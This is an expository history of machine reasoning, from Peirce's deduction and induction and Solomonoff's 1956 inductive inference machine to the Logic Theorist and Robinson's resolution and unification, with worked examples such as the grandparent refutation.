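# Deductive and inductive reasoning in machines, from resolution theorem proving to Solomonoff induction

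## Two kinds of inference and what a machine needs for each

A computer can produce statements that nobody typed into it by deduction, deriving them from others it already holds as a geometry student derives a theorem from axioms, or by induction, generalising from examples as a child works out which animals bark. Researchers have written programs of both kinds since the 1950s, and in the 1960s they gave each an ideal form. The ideal for deduction was resolution, a single rule of inference that can expose any contradiction in a set of logical statements. The ideal for induction was Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which assigns probabilities in advance to everything that a computer program could print. Neither became a practical thinking machine by itself. Many of the strongest systems of the 2020s combine deduction and induction, with a model trained on examples proposing an answer and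 a program that follows strict rules checking it.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

An inference is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is inductive if it runs from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general rule, and such an inference can fail although every observation was correct. In 1878 the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, showed how the two are related with three statements about a bag of beans:

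- Rule: every bean in the bag is white.
- Case: this handful came out of the bag.
- Result: the whole handful is white.

Deduction is inferring a result from a rule and a case. If every bean in a bag is white and a handful of beans came from that bag, then the handful must be white. Induction is inferring the rule from the case and the result. If a handful of beans from the bag are all white, we infer that every bean in the bag is white. This rule may be false, since the next bean could be black.

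Induction includes predicting a single case as well as inferring a general law from particular instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes the common dictionary definition, which covers only the inference to a general law, as outdated and too narrow. Predicting that the next bean from a bag will be white is induction, even without a commitment to any rule about the bag. For a machine that has to act, such predictions may be the only part of induction that matters. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that good decisions depend on the predictions and not on the models behind them.

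Mathematical induction, the proof method, is deduction despite its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) uses it to prove that every formula of a formal language contains as many left parentheses as right ones. The simplest formulas have no parentheses, and each rule for building longer formulas adds either none or a matched pair, so the parentheses balance in all of the infinitely many formulas. Finding balanced parentheses in a million formulas would be inductive evidence for the same claim, but it would not guarantee that the next formula balances.

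Peirce's three statements allow one more arrangement, in which one guesses the case from the rule and the result. If these beans are white and that bag holds only white beans, perhaps they came from that bag. Peirce called this hypothesis, and later abduction. Most philosophers now use "abduction" for inference to the best explanation. Igor Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of hearing that two friends who had fallen out badly are jogging together. One has no statistics about joggers, but concludes that the friends have made up because that would best explain the sighting. For Douven, induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction also appeals to explanatory merit.

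The boundary between induction and abduction is not firm. The philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special kind of abduction. Someone who concludes that all elephants are grey because this would best explain a long run of grey elephants is doing abduction by Douven's test, though the inference looks very much like induction. Usage has also changed. Douven (2025) points out in *Supplement to Abduction* that Peirce's writings on the subject never mention a *best* explanation. Computer scientists usually classify both kinds of inference as induction. The best explanation under consideration may be only "the best of a bad lot", in Bas van Fraassen's phrase, and this warning from the philosophical debate applies directly to their programs, which can choose only among hypotheses they can represent.

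New information can overturn an inductive conclusion, but adding premises never invalidates a deductive one. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it also follows from those premises together with any others, because whenever the larger set is true, so is the smaller one. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It lets a deductive program store each conclusion and never revisit it, unless someone withdraws a premise. Induction lacks this property, since one black bean overturns a rule that a hundred white ones supported. Abduction lacks it too. If we learn that the two joggers are former business partners with money matters to settle, we lose our reason for thinking they are friends again. Induction is open to such reversals because it is "ampliative", the philosophers' word for an inference whose conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. A deductive conclusion is already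 contained in its premises, however much work it takes to extract.

### Proof by manipulating symbols

To carry out deductions a machine needs an unambiguous language and a fixed list of permitted steps. The standard language is first-order logic, whose statements concern objects, their properties and the relations between them, with the symbols ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") to express generality. Peirce's deduction, for a single bean b, comes out like this:

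1. ∀x (FromBag(x) → White(x)). Premise: for all x, if x is from the bag, then x is white.
2. FromBag(b). Premise.
3. FromBag(b) → White(b). From line 1, with b in place of x.
4. White(b). From lines 2 and 3.

The last step uses modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". The program needs no knowledge of beans. It gets from line 1 to line 4 by comparing the shapes of expressions, and this would work just as well if "White" meant "heavy". In *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018) repeat a remark that legend attributes to the mathematician David Hilbert, that geometry would still have its axioms if one replaced "point", "line" and "plane" with "beer mug", "bench" and "table".

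Premises and conclusion can be related in two separate ways. The conclusion *follows from* the premises if no interpretation of the symbols makes the premises true and the conclusion false. It is *derivable* from them if the proof system's permitted steps lead from the premises to the conclusion. A proof system is sound if it derives only what follows, and complete if it can derive everything that follows. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a system with no rules is sound and a system that permits every step is complete. Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic has a proof system with both. But in higher-order logic, where "for all" can range over properties as well as objects, every sound mechanical proof system leaves out some statements that follow.

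Completeness guarantees that a proof can be found, but puts no limit on how long the search takes. If a statement follows from the premises, a program that goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, will eventually find a proof of it. If the statement does not follow, the program may run forever, and the user cannot in general tell whether a proof is still to come. Logicians call such a question semi-decidable. In propositional logic, which has only whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", a program can always settle the question by trying every combination of true and false. But n statements have 2ⁿ combinations, and for 300 statements that exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A working deductive program therefore needs some way of choosing what to try first. Kerber and colleagues compare it to a chess computer, in which the rules fix the legal moves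 and rules of thumb pick out the ones worth exploring.

### Turing's universal machine

Proving that no procedure can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is provable requires an exact definition of "procedure". Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave one by describing a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, which it reads one at a time. The current state and the symbol being read determine whether the machine writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and changes its state. Turing argued that these operations include all those that people use in computing a number. He then proved that no such machine can decide the provability of every first-order statement. The American logician Alonzo Church reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

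The same paper also contains an idea that induction needs, a method for turning any table of instructions that fully defines a machine's behaviour into a number. Turing's first example has four states and prints 010101… for ever. Its first instruction is to print 0, move right and go to state 2 if the machine is in state 1 on a blank square. Turing writes state *i* as D followed by *i* letters A, and symbol *j* as D followed by *j* letters C, where the blank is symbol 0 and the digit 0 is symbol 1. With R for "right" and a semicolon at the end, the instruction becomes `DADDCRDAA;`. He then replaces A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, R with 5 and the semicolon with 7, which gives 3133253117. All four instructions, end to end, make a 47-digit number that describes the machine completely.

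Turing designed a universal machine, which reads a description of any machine M from its tape and prints whatever M would print. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory, and the description on the tape is what programmers now call a program. For induction, this means that hypotheses can be listed and measured. Any regularity that a mechanical process could produce can be written as a program of definite length, so one can compare a rule that takes 47 digits to write down with one that takes 4,000. Solomonoff's universal prior is based on this comparison of lengths.

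### Bayes' rule

Comparing hypotheses in the light of data takes some arithmetic. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. For a hypothesis H and data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data come in, and P(H | D), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the average of P(D | H) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

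Suppose that a bag holds either only white beans or equal numbers of white and black beans, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Someone draws three beans, putting each one back and shaking the bag before the next draw, and all three are white. The probability of that is 1 if the bag is all white, and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 if it is mixed. The posterior probability that the bag is all white is therefore (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 8/9, and the probability that the next bean will be white is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. If the next bean were black, the probability that the bag is all white would fall to zero.

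A more suspicious person might have given the all-white bag a prior of only 1/10. The probability that the bag is all white then develops as follows:

| White beans drawn, no black ones | Starting from 1/2 | Starting from 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

After three draws the two people still disagree about which bag is more likely, but after ten they nearly agree. This requires both to have given the hypothesis a prior above zero, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever comes out of the bag.

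Rathmanner and Hutter compare this scheme to deduction, with the prior corresponding to the axioms, Bayes' rule to modus ponens and posteriors to theorems. The parallel is close because the step from prior and data to posterior is itself deductive. It is arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept the output. The risk in the induction lies in the list of hypotheses and the prior over them. The parallel fails on monotonicity, since new data often change a degree of belief, while a theorem still holds when axioms are added.

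### Hume's problem and Goodman's puzzle

Any useful prior favours hypotheses on which the future resembles the past. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this preference, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. He recognised two kinds of reasoning and argued that neither could justify it. Demonstration, as in geometry, establishes only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and a change in the course of nature, such as snow that tastes of salt, involves no contradiction. Reasoning from experience already assumes that the future will conform to the past, so using it here would be circular. Leah Henderson's later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, sets out the argument step by step and calls the missing premise the Uniformity Principle.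 Hume never suggested that people should or could stop relying on experience. He attributed this reliance to custom, a kind of natural instinct, and philosophers have since looked for a better justification.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different difficulty in the 1950s. Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in which respects. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so each one supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as it supports "all emeralds are green". Yet the two rules give different colours for every emerald not examined before t. (No emerald has to change colour for this.) The date in its definition is not enough to disqualify "grue", because which words need a date depends on which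 words we take as basic. If we start with "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green, then we need the date to define "green". A green thing is one that is grue if examined before t and bleen if not.

Bayes' rule cannot decide between the two hypotheses. Both give the observed colours probability 1, so the data leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The same problem arises without odd words like "grue". The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if the rule is doubling, but with 31 if the terms are the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining 1, 2, 3 and more points on it with straight lines. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data, so an inductive machine must favour some of them before the data arrive. Its designers may write that preference down as a prior or build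 it in without noticing. One obvious choice is to favour short programs, although Goodman's exchange of "green" for "grue" suggests that what counts as short will depend on the language.

### Where premises come from

Deduction has a similar difficulty. Soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. If the bag contains one black bean, every step of the four-line proof above can be valid and its last line still false. Contradictory premises are worse, because in first-order logic every statement follows from them.

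Mathematicians can lay down axioms and see what follows, but premises about the world have to be discovered, and Hume saw that reasoning alone could not discover them. Geometry helps an engineer apply a law of motion by giving the right dimensions for the parts of a machine. But the law itself came from experience, and "all the abstract reasonings in the world" would not have brought anyone a step nearer to it. "Every bean in the bag is white" is also a generalization from experience, unless somebody has looked at every bean. So a deductive machine that reasons about the world has to get its general premises either from people who write them down or from induction, and either source can be wrong.

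## 1955–1960: theorem provers and an inductive machine at the start of AI

In the summer of 1956, researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire discussed two designs for a reasoning machine. The Logic Theorist was designed to search for proofs from axioms that people gave it, taken from a logic book. Ray Solomonoff's inductive inference machine was meant to find its own rules from worked examples of arithmetic. Neither design had yet run on a computer.

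### How the Logic Theorist searched

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon taught in Pittsburgh. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) repeats a student's memory of Simon walking into class in January 1956 and announcing that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas.

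The book was *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter proves theorems of propositional logic from five axioms. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", they are:

- 1.2: (A ∨ A) → A
- 1.3: B → (A ∨ B)
- 1.4: (A ∨ B) → (B ∨ A)
- 1.5: (A ∨ (B ∨ C)) → (B ∨ (A ∨ C))
- 1.6: (B → C) → ((A ∨ B) → (A ∨ C))

A definition adds that P → Q is short for ¬P ∨ Q.

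The program worked backward from the statement it had to prove. It had four main methods:

- **Substitution** puts other expressions in place of the letters in an axiom or an earlier theorem, to make it match the goal.
- **Replacement** exchanges an expression for another that is the same by definition.
- **Detachment** is modus ponens in reverse. If the goal is B and the program already has A → B, it is enough to prove A.
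- **Chaining** applies to a goal of the form A → C. If the program already has A → B, it is enough to prove B → C, and if it has B → C, it is enough to prove A → B.

A search for a proof of P ∨ ¬P ("P or not P") can use all four:

1. The right-hand side of axiom 1.4 matches the goal, with P for B and ¬P for A. By detachment, it is enough to prove ¬P ∨ P.
2. By definition, ¬P ∨ P is the same as P → P.
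3. Axiom 1.3 gives P → (P ∨ P). By chaining, it is enough to prove (P ∨ P) → P.
4. That is axiom 1.2 with P for A, so the proof is finished.

Every step here is the right one, but a program has to search for the right steps. Several axioms may match a goal, each match produces a new subproblem, and each subproblem has matches of its own. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) proposed handling this with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution, similar to those they had observed in people solving problems. One heuristic is to work backward from the goal, which avoids generating theorems unrelated to it. The program also stopped working on a problem after a fixed amount of effort.

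The designers wanted to study the search for a proof, even though trying every combination of true and false values would have settled such statements much more quickly. Newell, Shaw and Simon's *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957) presents the program as a way to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems at all.

### Thirty-eight theorems out of fifty-two

According to Shrager's chronology, Newell and Simon brought a specification to Dartmouth, though people often say they brought a working program. They had tried parts of it by hand, with students and family members acting as components of the program, and expected it to prove the sixty-odd theorems of chapter 2. The program produced its first proofs by machine in late 1956 and early 1957, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. For theorem 2.85 it found a shorter and more direct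 proof than the one in the book, and Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted.

All 52 statements do follow from the axioms, so the 14 failures were failures of search. The program was sound but not complete.

Shrager got the program running again from code printed in a 1963 RAND report. With a limit of 20,000 machine cycles per theorem, it proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it. The results show how uneven such a search can be, since the program proved that P implies not-not-P but failed to prove the converse. The 1963 code was a version rewritten for teaching, so this run does not directly check the 1957 result. The run took a few seconds on a laptop, and Shrager estimates that JOHNNIAC would have needed hours.

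The program added each theorem it proved to its premises. In Shrager's run, it proved that P is equivalent to P ∨ P using theorem 2.20, P → (P ∨ Q), which it had proved earlier. Shrager calls this a primitive form of machine learning. It is not induction, because the stored theorem already followed from the axioms, and storing it only shortened later searches.

### A machine that learns from worked examples

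Solomonoff was a physics graduate working for a small technical firm in New York. His report *An Inductive Inference Machine*, dated 14 August 1956, describes a machine that would be given correctly worked problems and then fill in the missing digits of new ones. Solomonoff (1956) explained the machine with a simplified version and twenty sample problems, which he worked through on paper.

Each problem is a small grid of symbols. In the first few, the sign "=" means that the lower row repeats the upper one, but nobody tells the machine this. It first sees a complete example:

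```
= 1 0 1
  1 0 1
```

The next grids each have one digit missing. The machine looks for small patterns that would fill the gap, such as "below a 1 there is a 1", and checks them against everything it has seen. It drops any pattern with a counterexample. One symbol alone is not enough, because no symbol fills every square, so it moves on to pairs of neighbouring symbols:

| Problem | Upper row | Lower row | Pairs without a counterexample | Prediction |
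|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | = 0 ? | 0 1 | 1 above a 1; 1 to the right of a 0; 1 diagonally up and right from a 0 | 1 |
| 3 | = 0 0 1 1 | 0 ? 1 1 | 0 below a 0; 1 diagonally down and right from a 0 | none, because the two conflict |
| 4 | = 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 ? 1 0 | 1 below a 1 | 1 |
| 5 | = 1 0 0 1 | ? 0 0 1 | 1 below a 1 | 1 |

The diagonal patterns fit the first few examples only by chance, and further examples ruled them out. By the fourth problem only the vertical pattern was left, and it is the correct one for "=".

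Problems 6 to 10 bring in a new sign, "~", which means that the lower row has the opposite digits:

```
~ 0 0 1       ~ ? 1 1
  1 1 0         1 0 0
```

Now a 1 sometimes has a 0 below it, and every pair that had worked so far has a counterexample. The machine has to try groups of three symbols. One group, with a 0 immediately after "~" and above a 1, fits the gap in the right-hand grid, so the machine correctly predicts 0.

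The machine keeps the pattern and also the parts from which it made it. One part is the vertical pair, 0 over 1, together with the sign "~". The other is the arrangement that puts them side by side, which Solomonoff called a structure. The parts become useful in problem 12:

```
~ 1 ? 0 1
  0 1 1 0
```

Here the gap is one square further from the "~", so the old pattern does not fit. The machine tries arrangements close to the one that worked before, including one that leaves an empty square between the two parts. It puts "~" and the pair 0-over-1 into this arrangement and gets a new pattern that fits. It predicts 0, which is again correct. Solomonoff considered this recombination the heart of the problem of artificial intelligence, "how to get new good ideas from old ones".

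To decide which combinations to try first, the machine gives each part and each pattern a number called its utility. A new pattern has no record, so its utility comes from the utilities of its parts. Experience then gradually replaces this first estimate. In one of the report's simpler versions, the formula is:

U = (C + W × U₀) / (τ + W)

U₀ is the first estimate and W is the weight it carries. C is the number of missing digits to which the pattern has applied, and τ is the number of missing digits so far in all problems. If U₀ is 0.2 and W is 10, the utility starts at 0.2. If the pattern applies to 10 of the first 20 missing digits, the utility rises to 12/30, or 0.4. If it applies to 100 of the first 200, the utility reaches 102/210, or about 0.49, and the first estimate has little effect. This resembles the prior and posterior of Bayes' rule, although utility measures how often a pattern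 is useful rather than how likely it is to be true.

The machine could predict correctly without having understood the sign. In problems 15 and 16 it could again have connected "~" with opposite digits, but it ignored the sign and found the answer from a square block of four neighbouring digits. Solomonoff remarked that the machine had its own standard of simplicity and would learn the connection only when easier methods failed. This is a small example of Goodman's difficulty, since what counts as simple depends on the parts the machine starts with.

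Solomonoff expected more advanced versions of the machine to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English, but he had little evidence for this. He had worked out some patterns for binary addition with the carried digits written on a separate line, but he did not know whether the machine could learn addition without that line.

### The disagreement over probability

The Dartmouth workshop gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at the college, chose the term for a funding proposal that he wrote in 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, once someone had described that feature precisely enough. The Rockefeller Foundation provided about half the money they asked for. The workshop lasted roughly eight weeks, and most participants came for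 only part of it.

The fullest account of the discussions about induction is *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Solomonoff's widow, Grace. She relies mainly on his notebooks and describes the result as a "Ray's eye view". The evidence for McCarthy's views that summer therefore comes largely from the notes of Solomonoff, who disagreed with him.

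According to these notes, McCarthy thought that search was the only real problem, and that probabilistic methods would make the search far too large. He had already worried about the length of some searches when Solomonoff first presented his ideas on 10 July. Solomonoff's examples support McCarthy's concern. In problem 2, the machine has only three symbols, each of which can be either given or predicted, yet it makes 36 ordered pairs from them before arranging any on the grid. Solomonoff admits in the report that this search is exhaustive and not very efficient.

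Solomonoff wrote in his notes that a machine without probabilities could "be seriously disturbed forever by one ill-conceived example". The simplified machine in his report had this weakness. If a misprint in one of its examples put a 0 below a 1 right after the "=" sign, the machine would permanently drop the correct pattern, however often it had worked. Solomonoff acknowledged that a single error in the data could destroy much of the machine's ability to predict. He wanted a later version to answer with probabilities, so that a counterexample would weaken a pattern without eliminating it.

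Both men were right, but fixing either problem makes the other worse. Dropping a pattern at its first counterexample keeps the list of candidates short, while a machine that tolerates errors has to store and keep comparing many more.

Solomonoff was the only participant who worked entirely on probabilistic induction, but he had some support. Grace Solomonoff reports that Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, thought that learning needed some statistics and that deductive logic was "rather useless" for certain machines. Most of the others worked on deduction or on a particular game. Minsky sketched a program that would prove theorems of plane geometry, using diagrams to suggest intermediate steps. A diagram shows only one case, so it cannot prove a general theorem, but it can help a program choose which steps to try to prove. Rochester passed the idea to Herbert Gelernter, who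 presented a geometry prover in 1959.

The Logic Theorist had more influence at first. A paper on it appeared in the proceedings of a symposium on information theory that September. McCarthy had hoped to include Solomonoff's report as well, but he missed a deadline, and a much shorter version came out in 1957. Simon remembered the report as very imaginative, though Grace Solomonoff judged that it did not influence him. It did influence Minsky, who had been working on neural networks, machines loosely modelled on brain cells. Minsky later wrote that Solomonoff's scheme had completely replaced that approach, so the report on induction helped turn him toward symbolic methods. McCarthy began writing common-sense knowledge in formal logic in 1958.

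### The computer in the old house

Despite his doubts about probability, McCarthy gave Solomonoff an idea that became important for induction. McCarthy had argued in a talk that every well-defined mathematical problem can be stated as finding an input p that makes a given machine M print a desired output s. Solomonoff asked how this covered induction, such as continuing a long sequence of symbols that describes events in the real world.

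McCarthy answered the next day. In Solomonoff's 1997 recollection, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, McCarthy asked the group to imagine wandering through an old house and opening a door to find a computer printing that sequence. When it reached the end of the known part and was about to print the next symbol, he asked, "Wouldn't you bet that it would be correct?"

The suggestion turns prediction into McCarthy's kind of problem. If M is a universal machine, then p is a program that prints the sequence so far, and running it longer gives a prediction. But many programs print the same beginning and then continue differently. McCarthy's story has only one computer, so it gives no way to choose among them.

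According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), the participants got stuck at this point and took the idea no further. But Solomonoff discussed it at length in his notes on the meeting of 23 July 1956, where he wrote, "This idea may, indeed, work." The two accounts could both be right if Solomonoff kept working on the idea after the group dropped it. In November 1960 he published a report that filled the gap by giving shorter programs a higher probability.

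## 1960–1985: resolution theorem proving and its cost

The Logic Theorist had worked only in propositional logic, which lacks "for all" and "there exists". In 1960 Paul Gilmore of IBM published a proof procedure for full first-order logic, which includes them, and Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a faster one. Both procedures could in principle confirm any statement that follows from the premises, and both relied on a theorem from Jacques Herbrand's 1930 doctoral thesis.

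### Herbrand's theorem and the first provers

Suppose that a parent of a parent is a grandparent, that Ann is a parent of Bob, and that Bob is a parent of Carl. To prove that Ann is a grandparent of Carl, a program can assume that she is not and look for a contradiction. The rule about grandparents has three variables, which stand for the grandparent, the person in the middle and the grandchild. Replacing the variables with names gives variable-free instances, such as "if Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Carl, then Ann is a grandparent of Carl". Each statement in these instances, such as "Ann is a parent of Bob", is either true or false, so a program can check any finite collection of instances for a contradiction by trying every combination of true and false.

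According to Herbrand's theorem, a set of clauses is contradictory exactly when some finite set of its variable-free instances is contradictory. (Any set of first-order statements can be written as clauses, as explained below.) To form these instances, a program need only replace variables with names built from the symbols in the clauses. It can therefore generate instances in batches, starting with the simplest names, and test all the instances so far after each batch. If the clauses are contradictory, the program will eventually find a contradiction.

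But most of the instances are useless. The grandparent problem has three names, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 instances of the rule, and the proof needs only one. A thousand names would give a billion instances. Robinson reported in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) that Gilmore's program had found nothing after 21 minutes on an IBM 704 when given a small problem with three clauses. Davis and Putnam's method solved the same problem by hand in 30 minutes. Their method tested instances in a much better way, but it still generated them without regard to whether the proof needed them.

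Function symbols such as "the mother of" make the growth far worse, because they can be applied endlessly to build new names from old ones. Robinson's paper contains a contradictory pair of clauses with five function symbols, of which two apply to one name, two to a pair of names and one to three. Starting from a single name, there are 6 names after one round of building, 301 after two and more than 27 million after three. Showing the contradiction requires a name from the fifth round, when there are more than 10⁶⁰.

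John Alan Robinson ran into this problem while programming the Davis–Putnam procedure at Argonne National Laboratory, which had invited him for the summer of 1961. He had written his doctoral thesis on Hume's theory of causation and had paid little attention to modern logic. In *Logic and Logic Programming*, he recalls struggling with the "woeful combinatorial inefficiency" of generating instances. In 1962 a physicist at Argonne showed him a paper by Dag Prawitz, who computed the useful substitutions directly instead of trying them all. Herbrand's thesis had already contained this idea in a brief, obscure passage. By the summer of 1963 Robinson had built it into a single rule of inference, which he named resolution. The referee took more than a year to respond to his paper, which was published in January 1965.

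### From statements to clauses

A clause is a list of literals joined by "or". A literal is a plain or negated statement, such as Parent(ann, bob) or ¬Parent(ann, bob). To turn a problem into clauses, a program takes four steps:

1. Negate the goal and add it to the premises.
2. Rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B", and move each "not" inward. "Not for all x" becomes "for some x, not", and "not for some x" becomes "for all x, not".
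3. Replace each "there exists" with a new name.
4. Rewrite "A or (B and C)" as "(A or B) and (A or C)", split the result at each "and", and leave out "for all", since every remaining variable now has that meaning.

The new names in step 3 are called Skolem functions, after the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem. "Everyone has a parent", or ∀x ∃y Parent(y, x), becomes Parent(f(x), x), where f(x) names some parent of x. The name has to depend on x because different people can have different parents. "Someone is a parent of everyone", or ∃y ∀x Parent(y, x), needs only a constant and becomes Parent(a, x). The rewritten statement does not mean quite the same as the original, since it uses a symbol that the original lacks. But the rewritten set of statements is contradictory exactly when the original set is, which is sufficient for a search for contradictions.

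The grandparent rule contains a hidden "there exists": x is a grandparent of z if there is some y such that x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z. Because this "there exists" is in the "if" part, step 2 puts a "not" in front of it and turns it into "for all", so the rule needs no Skolem function. The whole problem has four clauses:

1. ¬Parent(x, y) ∨ ¬Parent(y, z) ∨ Grandparent(x, z)
2. Parent(ann, bob)
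3. Parent(bob, carl)
4. ¬Grandparent(ann, carl)

### Unification

Resolution cancels a literal in one clause against its negation in another. The two rarely match exactly, so the program first looks for a substitution that makes them identical. Robinson's unification algorithm, for two expressions, works as follows:

1. Start with no substitutions.
2. If the two expressions are identical, stop. They unify.
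3. Otherwise, read both from left to right up to the first place where they differ, and compare the two parts that begin there. If one part is a variable that does not occur inside the other part, replace that variable with the other part everywhere and return to step 2. If not, stop. The expressions do not unify.

To match Grandparent(x, z) with Grandparent(ann, carl), the algorithm finds the first place they differ and replaces x with ann. It then finds the next difference and replaces z with carl, which makes the two expressions identical.

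The textbook chapter *Resolution In First-Order Logic* illustrates the two ways unification can fail. The expressions f(x, g(y)) and f(g(u), h(z)) fail because g and h are different function symbols, which no substitution can change. The expressions f(x, g(x), x) and f(g(u), g(g(z)), z) fail less obviously. The algorithm replaces x with g(u) and u with z, then compares g(z) with z. Replacing z with g(z) would turn these into g(g(z)) and g(z), which still differ, and repeating the substitution would never make them equal. Step 3 therefore checks whether the variable occurs inside the term that would replace it.

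The algorithm always stops, because each replacement removes one variable. When it succeeds, it finds the most general substitution that works, and filling in more detail gives any other. For Parent(x, bob) and Parent(y, bob), it makes x and y the same person without specifying who. Replacing both with ann would also work, but would needlessly rule out every other parent of Bob.

### Three steps to a contradiction

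Suppose that one clause contains the literal A, another contains ¬B, and a substitution makes A and B identical. Resolution removes both literals, joins what remains of the two clauses with "or", and applies the substitution to the result. (If the clauses share variable names, the program first renames them.) For the grandparent problem this gives:

| New clause | From | Substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
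| 5 | 1 and 4 | x = ann, z = carl | ¬Parent(ann, y) ∨ ¬Parent(y, carl) |
| 6 | 5 and 2 | y = bob | ¬Parent(bob, carl) |
| 7 | 6 and 3 | none needed | the empty clause |

If Ann is not Carl's grandparent, then nobody is both a child of Ann and a parent of Carl (clause 5). Bob is a child of Ann, so he cannot be a parent of Carl (clause 6), but by clause 3 he is. Cancelling clause 6 against clause 3 leaves the empty clause. An "or" is true only if at least one of its members is true, so the empty clause is false under every interpretation, and the program has derived a contradiction.

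The program found the instance it needed by unification, without listing all 27. Adding another thousand people would not lengthen this refutation. Robinson's pair of clauses with more than 10⁶⁰ names takes a single resolution step, because unification computes the fifth-round name directly. If the denial had been ¬Grandparent(w, carl), the same three steps would have replaced w with ann. Later programs used such substitutions to answer questions, and others ran resolution backwards to propose general rules from examples.

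Single steps can also do a surprising amount of work. Robinson took a problem from algebra about a set of elements with an associative multiplication, so that (a·b)·c = a·(b·c). The equations s·a = b and a·t = b always have solutions s and t. The goal is to prove that some element e is a right identity, meaning that c·e = c for every c. Denying this means that for every element x there is some element, which a Skolem function names k(x), with k(x)·x ≠ k(x). The refutation again takes three steps:

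1. Associativity and the solutions s give a new clause: if b·x = b for one element b, then c·x = c for every element c.
2. Together with the denial, this means that b·x = b is never true.
3. But the equation b·t = b has a solution, which is a contradiction.

A person would break the first step into smaller ones, writing c as s·b and then deriving c·x = (s·b)·x = s·(b·x) = s·b = c. Logicians had traditionally designed their rules so that a person could see at a glance that each step was correct. Robinson dropped this requirement because a computer can check a complicated step as reliably as a simple one. According to Plaisted (2015), in *History and Prospects for First-Order Automated Deduction*, the theorem in this example was among the first that the Argonne group's prover proved.

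### Why resolution is sound and complete

Resolution is sound because any interpretation that makes two clauses true also makes the clause derived from them true. The two clauses are true for all values of their variables, so they remain true after the substitution, which leaves A in one and ¬A in the other. If A is true, ¬A is false, so the clause with ¬A must contain another true literal. If A is false, the clause with A must contain another true literal. Resolution removes only A and ¬A, so the other true literal remains in the new clause and makes it true. No interpretation can make the empty clause true, so if resolution reaches it, the premises and the negated goal cannot all be true together, and the goal follows from the premises.

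Robinson's completeness proof shows that every contradictory set of clauses has a refutation. By Herbrand's theorem, such a set has a finite collection of variable-free instances that is contradictory. Robinson first finds a refutation of these instances and then transfers it to the original clauses.

Resolution on variable-free clauses creates no new literals, and finitely many literals form only finitely many clauses, so the program eventually runs out of new clauses. Suppose it does so without producing the empty clause. We can then build an interpretation that makes every clause true by choosing truth values for the statements one at a time. We make each statement true unless that would leave some clause with only false literals, in which case we make it false. This fails only if both values of some statement A are ruled out. Then one clause contains ¬A and otherwise only false literals,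 and another contains A and otherwise only false literals. Resolving the two gives a clause whose literals were all false before we came to A, but our earlier choices left no such clause. The instances are therefore not contradictory, so a contradictory collection must lead to the empty clause.

The remaining step is called lifting. Whenever two variable-free instances resolve, the general clauses behind them also resolve, and the variable-free result is an instance of the general one. In the grandparent problem, resolving the instance about Ann, Bob and Carl with clause 4 gives ¬Parent(ann, bob) ∨ ¬Parent(bob, carl), which is clause 5 with bob in place of y. Lifting works because unification finds the most general substitution. Lifting each step of the refutation in turn produces a refutation that also ends in the empty clause, since replacing variables with names cannot make a non-empty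 clause empty.

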